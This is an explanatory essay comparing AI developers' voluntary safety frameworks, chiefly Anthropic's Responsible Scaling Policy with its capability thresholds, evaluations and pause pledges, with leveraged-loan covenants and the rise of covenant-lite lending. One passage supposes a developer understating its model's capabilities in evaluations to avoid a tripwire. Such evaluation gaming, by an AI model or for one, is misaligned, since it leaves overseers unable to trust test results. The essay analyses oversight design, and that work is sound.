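# Voluntary AI safety commitments compared with loan covenants: how competition loosens them and what follows

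## Loan covenants and AI safety commitments: what each one promises

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have published policies, known as safety frameworks, on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. In its framework, a developer names an ability it would regard as dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for that ability. The developer promises to add safeguards, or to stop, if the test finds it. Developers first made these promises voluntarily. Some laws now refer to them, but developers still write most of the terms.

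Lenders have relied on promises of this form for much longer. A covenant is a promise in a loan contract that limits what the borrower may do or sets a financial ratio it must meet. Like a safety framework, it has a limit fixed in advance, a test and a consequence. Over the past two decades, lenders stopped including covenants tested every quarter in most large loans to risky companies. Loans without them made up just over 10 percent of that market in 2007 and more than 80 percent in 2020, according to *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Economists and lawyers have since measured much of what happened and why. Their evidence may help explain why AI safety commitments, which have a much shorter record, loosen and what harm that does later.

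### A loan with a quarterly test, and a loan without one

Marlow Packaging is an invented company owned by a private equity firm, which buys whole companies with a mix of its investors' money and borrowed money. Marlow itself is the borrower and owes 500 million dollars. That is a lot for a company of its size, so the debt is a leveraged loan, which is a loan to a company that already has high debt or a low credit rating. No single bank wants to hold all of it, so a lending group of banks and investment funds shares the loan. One bank acts as agent and handles the payments and paperwork, and the lenders vote on anything important.

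The lenders worry that if Marlow takes a gamble and wins, the owner will keep most of the gain, but if it loses, the lenders will bear much of the loss. Legal scholars call this an agency problem, because one party makes decisions with another party's money. *The Lost Promise of Private Ordering* (Hwang, Nili and McClane, 2024) recounts that scholars long saw covenants as a powerful remedy, since lenders can use them to hold a borrower to the lenders' preferences.

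A covenant has force because breaking it can count as a default, even if the borrower hasn't missed a payment. Schwarcz (2025) lists covenants among the typical "secondary defaults" and sorts them into affirmative ones (things the borrower must do, such as delivering its accounts) and negative ones (things it must not do, such as selling its best factory without consent). The covenants most relevant here concern a financial ratio. The law firm Proskauer expects most leveraged deals with a regular financial test to have just one, a ceiling on debt compared with EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). EBITDA is a rough measure of the profit from which a company can pay its lenders.

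Marlow's EBITDA over the past year is 100 million, so its ratio is 500 ÷ 100 = 5.0, below the contract's limit of 6.0. With the debt unchanged, EBITDA could fall by a sixth, to about 83 million, before the ratio reached that limit. Then a large customer leaves and EBITDA drops to 80 million, which raises the ratio to 500 ÷ 80 = 6.25.

Suppose the loan has a maintenance covenant, which lenders test at regular intervals, usually each quarter, regardless of what the borrower has done. After the quarter ends, Marlow's finance director sends the agent bank the accounts and a signed calculation. Marlow has breached the covenant, even though it has paid all its interest on time. Unless Marlow or its owner fixes the breach within the time the contract allows, the lenders may declare a default and demand the whole 500 million immediately.

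The lenders know that Marlow does not have 500 million. Most lenders want a fixed return, as Simple Model's *The Unbearable Lightness of Private Loan Covenants* points out, and do not want to take over a packaging business. So the two sides negotiate. The lenders may grant a waiver, an agreement to overlook the breach, in exchange for a fee, a higher interest rate or tighter terms. They may also press the private equity firm to put in money of its own. Twenty million would be enough, because using it to repay debt would bring Marlow's ratio back to 480 ÷ 80 = 6.0.

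If Marlow had the same debt and the same bad quarter under a covenant-lite loan, its main lenders would have no maintenance covenant. Everyone in the lending group would still receive the accounts and could calculate the ratio, but a ratio of 6.25 would not be a breach. Marlow would owe no fee and need no waiver, and its owner would have no reason to call anyone.

A covenant-lite loan usually keeps incurrence covenants, which apply only when the borrower takes a named step, such as borrowing more or paying its owner a dividend. Lenders run this test at the time of the proposed transaction (Sidley, *Private Credit Perspectives*, 2026). If Marlow's limit for new borrowing is also 6.0, it cannot now borrow another 50 million to buy a competitor, but it can carry on as it is. If EBITDA falls again the next year, to 60 million, the ratio rises to 8.3, and the lenders can do little except wait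 or sell their share of the loan. Marlow owes 45 million a year in interest at 9 percent, so it may keep paying for some time. The lenders may first be able to step in when it misses a payment, and by then the business could be worth a good deal less.

This arithmetic does not prove that the first loan is better. The lost customer might return in the spring, in which case the quarterly test would have made Marlow pay a fee and taken up several weeks of its managers' attention for nothing. The maintenance covenant gives the lenders an early right to be heard, but whether that right is worth the fee and the managers' time is an empirical question.

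### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, by using more computing power in training or by improving the methods. The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). Level 1 was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for the models of the day, including Claude 2. Level 3 was the first threshold that a future model might cross.

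That line is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model could reach Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It could also reach Level 3 by showing early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks. Only the second test includes a number. Once Marlow and its lenders agree on what counts as EBITDA, a ratio of 6.25 leaves them little to dispute, but honest experts could disagree for a long time over whether a model raises the risk "substantially".

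Anthropic promised to run evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities, to find out whether a model had reached a threshold. It would run them at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods. It would also run them every three months, because a finished model can become more capable when people adjust it further or connect it to new tools. The fourfold rule resembles an incurrence covenant because it applied when the developer took a particular action, while the three-month rule resembles a maintenance covenant because it applied whatever the developer did.

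Anthropic also aimed to design its evaluations to trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of real danger. It would test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model should not become dangerous between tests. Marlow's lenders similarly set its limit at 6.0 rather than at the ratio where they expect the company to fail.

Each level required two groups of safeguards, containment measures and deployment measures. Containment measures had to be ready before Anthropic trained a Level 3 model, and were mostly meant to prevent theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Criminal groups should be unlikely to succeed in stealing them, and even a hostile state should find it expensive. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model, inside the company or outside. For instance, expert testers had to try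 hard to extract information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, and the model could be used only if they failed.

The consequence came in steps. If an evaluation triggered and the next level's containment measures already existed, Anthropic would activate them and go on training. If they did not exist, it would pause and examine how dangerous the model really was. From there the policy had three branches:

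- If the evaluation turned out to have been too cautious, Anthropic would write new evaluations, update the policy and resume training.
- If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights at once, and its leaders would consider deleting them.

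A threshold joined to an action of this sort is a tripwire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the broader term "if-then commitment" for a developer's promise to take certain measures if a model turns out to have a certain ability.

In its safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay releasing new models whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with the policy's safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause. Its later statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called the pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

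*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, credits the policy with spreading the idea to other companies but argues that Anthropic presented it misleadingly, because the text never strictly required a pause. The three branches partly support this. While the commitment lasted, training had to stop if an evaluation triggered and the safeguards were missing. But how long it stayed stopped depended on whether the evaluation had been too cautious, which Anthropic would decide itself. Marlow would have the same freedom if, on reaching 6.25, it could conclude that 6.0 had been too strict.

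Some of the policy's procedures resemble those in loan agreements. The policy required a designated officer to report to the board every quarter on how well the company was keeping its commitments, including any deficiencies. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, and the board first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help govern the company. Anthropic had to publish each change before it took effect.

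Two provisions dealt with other developers. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions after consulting governments. A footnote excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring risk, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Short of such an emergency, Anthropic rejected the argument from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already created by other developers' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) documents that several later frameworks accept this argument. Some contain a competitor clause, which makes a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do.

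### From one framework to twelve

In July 2023, before Anthropic published its policy, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, which *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those commitments mostly covered current good practice, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights, and they set no threshold at which the companies' duties would increase. The idea of such thresholds came from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic thanked METR for substantial advice.

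OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of the twenty that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu collected every public version of these documents for *Silent Revision* (2026).

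The number of safety frameworks that AI companies have published is a poor guide to how much they have promised. Of twelve frameworks, METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The four without conditions for halting development were from Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI. A loan contract can likewise run to hundreds of pages and contain no maintenance covenant.

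The documents also keep changing. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. A California law, SB 53, now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. These companies must describe their thresholds, but the law lets them decide where to set them.

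### An analogy that needs testing

No one seems to have compared AI safety frameworks with loan covenants before. Writers who look to finance for a model have mostly used bank regulation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts six mechanisms for AI from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Under this scheme, faster growth in capability would automatically require stronger safeguards, much as riskier assets require a bank to hold more capital. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects fifty older devices for checking power, such as the football referee and the engineer's stamp. The list includes bank capital ratios and stress tests but not loan covenants. The paper also warns that such analogies illustrate principles but do not prove that an arrangement from one field will work in another, which applies to the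 comparison with covenants too.

An article in the National Law Review suggests that lenders to businesses that depend heavily on AI might include a covenant requiring the borrower to maintain reasonable AI governance. The borrower would then be making a promise about AI to an actual lender, but the article proposes a use for covenants and doesn't compare them with voluntary AI safety commitments.

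One reason to prefer covenants to bank capital requirements as a model for voluntary promises is that borrowers and lenders agree to covenants in a market. A borrower with several eager lenders can bargain a covenant away, whereas a supervisor imposes a capital ratio by law, and a bank cannot escape it by finding a more lenient supervisor. AI safety frameworks also began as promises that no law required, made by companies that compete hard with one another. If competition weakens such promises, lending is a sensible place to look for signs of how it does so.

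Loans and AI commitments still differ greatly. A lender can charge more interest for a loan with weak covenants, and it usually gets back part of the debt after a default. Analysts can calculate that share, called the recovery rate, exactly. A dangerous model might harm people who never agreed to any terms, and some of that harm would be impossible to compensate for. So a finding about loans applies to AI only where the same cause is present. The most obvious obstacle is that Marlow made its promise to lenders who hold a signed contract and have 500 million dollars at stake, while Anthropic described its own policy as a set of protocols that it was "unilaterally adopting".

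## What a covenant does when it is breached, and who would do it for AI

Anthropic's policy has no lender behind it. How much that matters depends on what lenders do when a borrower breaks a covenant. Mostly they use the breach to gain a say in how managers run the company.

### Why lenders want a say

An owner of a limited liability company can lose only the money it invested. Suppose Marlow's business is worth 520 million dollars if it carries on as usual. After debts of 500 million, the owner's stake is worth 20 million. A manager proposes an expansion with an even chance of making the business worth 700 million or 200 million. The average is 450 million, so the expansion would reduce the expected value of the business by 70 million.

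The owner should still want the plan, because the owner would receive 200 million if it worked and nothing if it failed. That averages 100 million, which is 80 million more than the owner's present stake is worth. The lenders would receive 500 million or 200 million, an average of 350 million, which is 150 million less than they would receive without the plan.

Smith and Warner (1979), in *On financial contracting*, examined how bond contracts deal with this conflict. They found no extensive restrictions on which investments a company may make, and argued that such restrictions would be expensive to use. Lenders instead limited dividends and new borrowing, which gave owners a reason to choose investments that were good for the whole firm.

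Those limits address dangers that lenders can foresee. A covenant on a financial ratio also helps with dangers they can't foresee, because it settles who will make decisions when the company gets into trouble.

### A signal that decides who is in charge

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published the best-known theory of this arrangement in 1992. Hart (2001) explains it in *Financial Contracting*, starting from the fact that no contract can cover every future. Hardly anyone in 1980 foresaw the internet, so a computer maker and a software company signing a contract that year could not have agreed what to do about it. But they could have agreed on who would decide when something unexpected happened.

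In the model, a founder has an idea but no money, so an investor funds the project. The project produces cash, which they share. It also produces private benefits, which only the founder enjoys, such as satisfaction, reputation or the power to give jobs to friends. Later, one of them must decide whether to continue the project or close it. The investor will consider only the cash, while the founder will also consider the private benefits.

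In Hart's example, the founder gets a tenth of the cash and a private benefit of 100 dollars from continuing the project. If continuing would lose 200 dollars in cash, the founder would bear only 20 dollars of that loss and keep the benefit of 100, so he would continue, even though he and the investor together would be 100 dollars worse off. The investor would close the project, which is the better choice.

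If continuing would lose only 80 dollars, the project is worth keeping, because the founder's benefit of 100 exceeds the loss. The founder would continue, but the investor would still close it to avoid her nine-tenths share of the loss. If the two states are equally likely, each arrangement produces the following total gain or loss compared with always closing.

| Who decides | Bad state (cash loss of 200) | Better state (cash loss of 80) | Average |
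|---|---|---|---|
| Founder in both states | −100 | +20 | −40 |
| Investor in both states | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Investor in the bad state, founder in the better one | 0 | +20 | +10 |

A contract produces the most value when it gives the investor control only in the bad state. A court can't easily tell how much a founder enjoys his work, so the contract needs a signal that outsiders can verify, such as low earnings. Goldstein's lecture notes, *Financial Contracting*, say this arrangement comes very close to the ideal if the signal closely follows the true state. Goldstein notes a limitation, which is that control shifts in the model because the state is bad, not because the firm defaults. The model therefore describes a maintenance covenant rather well, though it fits ordinary debt less closely.

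The founder and investor cannot always rely on bargaining to settle whether the project stays open. If the founder controlled the project in the bad state, the investor could pay him to close it. He would want at least 80 dollars and she would pay up to 180, so they should reach a deal. But an investor who expects to pay for good decisions may not recover her money, and may refuse to fund the project at all. If the investor had control in the better state, the founder would need to pay her at least 72 dollars to keep the project open, but he has no money and cannot transfer to her the satisfaction he gets from the project.

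Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that the theory's main result needs an additional condition. Bolton himself, in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control* (2014), calls the model too abstract to be a practical tool and the idea of private benefits somewhat vague. But real contracts fit the model's broad outline. Hart reports a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. Investors in these companies could gain control of the votes or the board if, for example, earnings fell below a set level.

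### What happens after a breach

A company that breaches a covenant is usually already in decline, so it might have cut its spending anyway. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment*, tried to separate the effect of the breach from that of the decline. They studied loans to American companies between 1994 and 2005 that set a minimum for net worth (assets minus debts) or for the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts). They chose these two measures because lenders define them in much the same way across loans, whereas the meaning of "debt" in a debt-to-EBITDA test varies.

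Their method, a regression discontinuity design, relies on the limit being sharp. If the minimum net worth is 1 billion dollars, a company with 1.05 billion should differ little from one with 0.95 billion, except that the second company's lenders can demand repayment. A sudden change in behaviour at the limit is therefore probably due to the breach.

After a breach, investment in buildings and equipment fell by about 1 percent of the company's capital per quarter, a drop of 13 percent from its earlier level. Chava and Roberts found a similar drop, between 0.7 and 1.0 percent of capital, when they looked only at companies close to the limit. Breaches were common. Of the companies with a current-ratio covenant, 37 percent breached it at some point, as did 31 percent of those with a net-worth covenant.

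The cuts varied widely around the average. Companies borrowing from a lender for the first time cut investment by 1.7 percent of capital, while those with a long-standing lender barely changed theirs. Companies with a single lender cut it by 2.3 percent, compared with 0.3 percent where a large group shared the loan. Chava and Roberts interpret this as lenders intervening where they have most reason to distrust the managers. They warn against treating the fall in investment as good or bad in itself, since lenders may stop wasteful projects or profitable ones.

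Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) concluded in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* that lenders' actions raised the value of the average company in breach. They searched the regulatory filings of American non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008 and found that 10 to 20 percent reported a breach in any given year.

A working paper with the same title, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), covers 8,945 companies and 4,412 new breaches, though its figures may differ from the published ones. Fewer than 7 percent of the companies disappeared from the data because of financial distress within a year, so most were not close to collapse. Lenders almost always waived the breach but charged for doing so.

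Digital Generation Systems broke its limit on debt in September 2005 and received a waiver in November. In return, the lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million and raised its interest rate by one percentage point. They also halved the amount it could spend on equipment and began checking that spending every quarter instead of every year. The company had very strong cash flow the following year.

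Boards forced out chief executives more often after a company breached a covenant. In the year before a breach, about 1.5 percent were forced out per quarter. The rate doubled in the quarter of the breach and reached nearly 4 percent in the next. After allowing for poor performance, Nini and colleagues estimated that a breach added almost 4 percentage points to a chief executive's risk of dismissal over the following year. These figures cover only companies in the S&P 1500 share index.

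Performance then improved. A year after the breach, annual operating cash flow was higher, by 2.7 percent of assets, than at companies that had suffered similar declines without a breach. Share prices fell in the month companies reported a breach, but over the next two years the shares beat a risk-adjusted benchmark by about 5 percent a year. By the fifth year, the researchers could no longer distinguish the cumulative gain from zero.

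This evidence comes from timing and comparisons with similar companies rather than a controlled experiment, so some of the recovery might have happened without the lenders. Still, if poor results alone were responsible, we would expect boards to have started dismissing more chief executives during the year of decline before the breach, and they did not. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*, which uses US Census data, found that companies in breach made their cuts and closures mainly in side businesses and less productive sites. These changes were concentrated in cases where, among other things, the main lenders knew the industry, so a lender without that knowledge might do less good with the same powers.

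A limit can also affect a company without giving its lenders control. *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* documents a sudden fall in investment when companies trigger incurrence covenants, which restrict certain actions but leave the owners in charge. A tripwire that automatically barred a release might work similarly, provided the developer could not lift the bar unilaterally.

All this burdens borrowers, including healthy ones that work to stay within their limits. In Adler's model in *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment* (2025), the benefits outweigh that burden, and total investment is 4.7 percent higher with covenants than without them. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a reason to doubt that strict terms must hold an industry back.

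### Matching the parts

A loan and a safety framework have similar parts, but different people control them. The table compares Marlow's loan with the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026. A compliance certificate is the signed calculation that Marlow's finance director sends to the agent bank.

| In the loan | In a safety framework | Who decides in Marlow's loan | Who decides at Anthropic |
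|---|---|---|---|
| Financial ratio and its limit | Capability threshold | Marlow and its lenders agree on it | The company sets it |
| Compliance certificate | Evaluation report | Marlow calculates; lenders can dispute the result | Staff write it; the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve it |
| Default | Pause or withheld release | Lenders choose whether to enforce | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
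| Amendment or waiver | Policy revision | Lenders must consent | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Marlow and Anthropic both measure themselves, but Marlow can't decide that its own breach is harmless or rewrite the limit after missing it. At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer, an employee, proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it and jointly makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must approve that assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. Otherwise they learn of the decision afterwards.

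Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must commission an external review if a risk report covers a model that meets the policy's definition of being able to automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers may publish their disagreement, but they can't stop a release. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but doesn't assess whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties judged which safety arguments were adequate.

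Another difference is that nobody paid the developer for its promise. Marlow accepted a quarterly test to get its loan, and its lenders can charge for loosening it. A developer that raises a capability threshold may lose some goodwill, but it owes no one a fee. Outsiders also have no interest rate from which to judge how much protection a revision has removed.

Most of the loss would fall on people outside the arrangement. In Marlow's expansion, the lenders stood to lose 150 million dollars on average, but they had chosen to lend, charged interest for the risk and obtained a contract. If the general public bore that loss instead, the owner would have the same incentive to gamble, but the public would have none of those protections. Legal scholars call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Once the harm exceeds its assets, the company pays nothing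 more in damages for causing further harm. Millions of strangers also couldn't easily pay the founder to stop, as Hart's investor could.

A less obvious difference is that Marlow breaches its covenant when business is bad and it needs its lenders' patience, whereas a developer crosses a capability threshold when its research has gone well. The model that crosses it may be the developer's most valuable product yet, so the tripwire would take away the developer's freedom when it is commercially strongest.

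Hart considered contracts that would pass control to the investor in good times. They can make sense in theory, for instance when a start-up has outgrown its founder, but Kaplan and Strömberg did not find them in practice. Hart's possible explanation is that a founder has little reason to work for success if he would lose his job as a result. The founder might even manipulate the accounts to make a good result look bad. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to understate its model's capabilities in an evaluation.

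Sincere optimism could have the same effect as self-interest. Bolton recalls that the first version of the 1992 model had no private benefits. Instead, the founder believed in risky projects more than the financier did and wanted to keep control in the situations where they disagreed most, which were likely to be those with the best prospects. Other economists persuaded him and Aghion to drop the idea. The idea fits AI developers well, since a company that has just built a very capable model may sincerely think outsiders exaggerate the danger.

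### Who could take the lender's place

A group taking the lender's role would need something the developer wants, a reason to withhold it after a threshold is crossed, and access to the evidence. Several groups have one or two of these.

**The board or a trust** can withhold approval, and a board can usually dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's trust can also demand an external review and must approve the choice of reviewers, powers it gained in April 2026, but it cannot veto changes to the policy. Evidence from lending suggests that a board may need someone outside the company to press it before it uses its powers. The boards that Nini and colleagues studied could have dismissed their chief executives at any time, yet in Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge*, Sufi observes that shareholders "don't seem to do anything until the violation of the covenant". *Creditor Control Rights and Board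 Independence* shows that breaches also lead to turnover among independent directors, especially where the chief executive stays.

**Staff** can withhold their work, which is hard to replace at short notice, and some of them know more about the company than most lenders learn about a borrower. Anthropic promises to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees. It also lets staff report suspected violations anonymously and says it will not use non-disparagement terms to stop them raising safety concerns in public. But staff have no vote on whether a model is released. An employee who resigns alone gives up a salary and changes little, and employees who own shares benefit from the company's growth.

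**Investors** can refuse to provide the next round of money, a serious threat to a company that spends heavily on computing. They could also ask for the staged control rights that venture capitalists use. But a shareholder, like Marlow's owner and unlike its lenders, gains from a gamble whose losses fall on others. A bank that lent to an AI developer would be more cautious, but only about dangers that threatened its repayment.

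**Customers** can switch to another developer, sometimes within days, and they have good reason to if a model gives them bad advice or leaks their data. A company that buys programming help has much less reason to switch if the same model might help a stranger make a weapon. Customers also see little of the evidence about that danger beyond what the developer publishes.

**The state** can withhold permission to operate and fine a developer without the developer's agreement, and it can act for people who never signed anything. It has the strongest powers of any candidate, but under California's law it enforces thresholds that the developer chose.

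Insurers come closest to the lender's position, because they would pay for some of the harm. According to Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, they can refuse cover, make it depend on safety practices, charge riskier companies more, monitor them, and reject claims from those that broke the terms. But insurance can also make a company more careless, since someone else will pay. Trout asks when insurers' efforts outweigh that carelessness. He expects those efforts to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than customers, where ordinary market pressure is weakest.

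A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe anyway has little reason to buy insurance against one. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, that would take on the catastrophic risks ordinary policies exclude. He concludes that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments require it. Scholars he cites have documented insurers that underpriced risk to win market share. Like lenders, those insurers let competition weaken their own protection even though they had money at stake.

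## How competition among lenders removed covenants from most large loans

A borrower's results usually improve after it breaches a covenant and its lenders intervene, and the lenders get better terms. Yet lenders gave up most of the tests that allowed them to intervene, even though their own money was at stake. Economists have offered several explanations, including a rush of cash into loan funds and a sensible decision to stop bothering healthy companies. More than one of these can be true, and economists can only partly tell them apart using the data.

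### The share of covenant-lite loans since the 2000s

Banks once put maintenance covenants in almost every loan to a risky company. *Covenant-Light Contracts and Creditor Coordination* (Becker and Ivashina, 2016) tracks how this practice changed in new American leveraged loans.

| Period | Covenant-lite share of new leveraged loans |
|---|---|
| Before the boom of 2006–2007 | A small fringe |
| Second quarter of 2007 | 25% |
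| 2008 | None |
| End of 2012 | Above 25% |
| First quarter of 2014 | 43% (54% by value) |
| 2015 | 70% |

The 25 percent covers new loans in one peak quarter, so it isn't comparable with the lower figure for 2007 in *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects*. That paper puts the share above 80 percent by 2020. In September 2025 the rating agency Moody's called the number of loans that still had maintenance covenants "small and shrinking", according to InvestmentNews' *Private equity leans on weaker credit safeguards, Moody's says* (2025). By April 2026 Moody's said weak covenants were the norm for the vast majority of term loans of the type that banks sell to funds, according to Wallstreetcn's *Moodys Warns* (2026).

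Covenant-lite lending stopped completely in 2008 and started again in 2009. Borrowers and lawyers must still have known how to write such contracts, so the supply of money seems a better place to start explaining the pause than the contract itself.

### How the looser bid wins

Suppose Marlow's loan is coming due, and its owner asks two banks, Alder and Birch, to bid for the mandate, the job of arranging the new loan. The winner will commit to lending the whole $500 million and then sell most of the loan to investment funds. It will earn a fee of perhaps 2 percent, or $10 million.

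Alder offers an interest rate of 9 percent and a maintenance covenant with a limit of 6.0. Birch offers 9.25 percent, with no maintenance covenant for the funds that buy the loan. Birch's offer would cost Marlow an extra 1.25 million a year. But the owner remembers the quarter in which it would have needed 20 million to bring Marlow's ratio back to 6.0. It thinks the extra interest is a cheap way to avoid another such demand, so it chooses Birch.

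Alder has lost 10 million in fees over a clause that would mostly have protected somebody else. It leaves the covenant out of its next bid, and once both banks do that, neither can charge an extra quarter point for omitting it. The owner's lawyers also start the next negotiation from Marlow's contract. In Europe, private equity firms' earlier deals still generally lead to looser terms, according to CreditSights' *European Loans March Wrap Up*.

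A fund that Birch has offered 5 million of the loan, or 1 percent, can't restore the covenant by refusing to buy. Another fund will take the 5 million, and the one that refused will be left holding cash. So every fund might buy the loan without the covenant, even if every fund would prefer a loan with it.

Some fund managers may not want the covenant. A manager with 400 loans has little time to negotiate with one borrower about a bad quarter. She buys the same loan as a manager who wanted a covenant but couldn't get one, so which kind of manager is more common can't be inferred from the growth of covenant-lite lending.

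Funds have sometimes also accepted less interest on covenant-lite loans. In 2019 the investors Brookfield and GIC bought the American railway operator Genesee & Wyoming, partly with a covenant-lite term loan of 2.55 billion dollars. *Market Trends 2019/20 M&A Financing* reports that the loan's margin over the benchmark rate began at 2.5 to 2.75 percentage points and fell to 2 points during the sale.

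### Money from loan funds

The largest buyers of leveraged loans are collateralised loan obligations, or CLOs. A CLO is a fund that buys a pool of loans with money raised by selling investors claims on the pool, some of which are paid before others. CLOs held about 45 percent of new leveraged loans in 2013. Mutual funds that invest in loans held another 27 percent, up from about 10 percent in 2006. Banks arranged the loans but kept only about a tenth of them in 2014.

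Becker and Ivashina first checked whether borrowers had driven the change. Many finance directors had disliked dealing with their lenders during the 2008 crisis and might have become willing to pay more to avoid doing so again. If so, the extra interest on covenant-lite loans should have risen as those loans became more common.

The extra interest on covenant-lite loans fell. In the first half of the period after the crisis, these loans paid an average of 6.15 percentage points over the benchmark rate, against 4.68 for loans with maintenance covenants. In the second half they paid 4.45 and 4.36. The drop could be because better companies moved into covenant-lite loans, so Becker and Ivashina looked at companies that were replacing an existing loan. At first, those that switched to a covenant-lite loan paid about 0.7 points more than those that kept their covenants. Later they paid nothing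 extra, much as Marlow's quarter point disappeared once Alder copied Birch.

The combination of lower prices and higher volume suggests that lenders had become more willing to offer covenant-lite loans. Becker and Ivashina compared the covenant-lite share with monthly inflows to funds. The share was 7.8 percentage points higher when inflows to CLOs were one standard deviation higher, and 2.1 points higher when inflows to mutual funds were one standard deviation higher. Together, these inflows accounted for about half the variation in the share over time.

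Becker and Ivashina also tested whether an overheated market was responsible for covenant-lite lending. Their measures included how quickly banks sold new loans and the price at which the loans first traded. These had a weaker and less consistent relationship with covenant-lite lending, but they say their results don't rule out overheating. They cite Jeremy Stein, who argued in 2013, when he was a Federal Reserve governor, that investors can compare a fund's yield with a benchmark but can't easily see what control rights the fund has given up to get that yield. A manager under pressure to raise returns therefore has a reason to give up those rights.

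The inflow data fit two explanations for the loss of covenants equally well. New funds may have less need for covenants because they don't want to monitor borrowers. They also bring more cash to compete for the same loans, which weakens the bargaining position of every lender, including those that do want to monitor.

### The trouble of getting many lenders to agree

Becker and Ivashina favour the explanation based on different needs. A covenant is useful only if the lenders can agree on what to do after a breach, and agreement gets harder as their number grows. Chava and Roberts found that companies in breach cut their investment far less when a large group of lenders shared the loan, which is consistent with this explanation. The number of fund managers active in the market rose from 74 in 2000 to 307 in 2007, fell by almost half after the crisis, and reached 316 by the middle of 2014.

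If coordination is the problem, loans with more funds in the lending group should be covenant-lite more often, even among loans from the same month. Becker and Ivashina tested this on 31,836 risky loans from 2001 to 2014. A loan was about 2 percentage points more likely to be covenant-lite for each additional CLO in the group, and the figure for each additional mutual fund was almost the same. The number of funds also seemed to matter more than the share of the loan they held.

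Disagreement among lenders had a separate effect. A CLO's manager usually earns most from the riskiest claims on the fund, which gain if a troubled company delays dealing with its problems, while a mutual fund's manager has no such reason to favor delay. Loans in which both kinds of fund held substantial and roughly comparable shares were about 25 percentage points more likely to be covenant-lite, though few loans were split this way. Mutual funds with more holdings also tended to have more of their money in covenant-lite loans, as we would expect if busy managers have little use for covenants.

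None of this proves that dispersed lenders caused any particular loan to lose its covenant. The arranger writes the contract before it knows exactly who will buy the loan, and funds that don't want to monitor borrowers may pick loans that don't require it. Becker and Ivashina acknowledge this, and they leave open whether it is wise to fund so many companies with passive money. But they do offer a reason for calm, which is that bonds have always had many scattered owners and no maintenance covenants, and leveraged loans now have similar owners.

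### A test for the banks alone

A lending group can avoid most of the bargaining over a covenant by letting only a few members enforce or renegotiate it. Leveraged loans usually have two parts, a term loan, which the borrower receives all at once, and a credit line, which it can draw on when it needs cash. Berlin, Nini and Yu (2019) found in *Concentration of Control Rights in Leveraged Loan Syndicates* that credit lines almost always kept their financial covenants while term loans were losing theirs. Only the lenders on the credit line could enforce or renegotiate those covenants.

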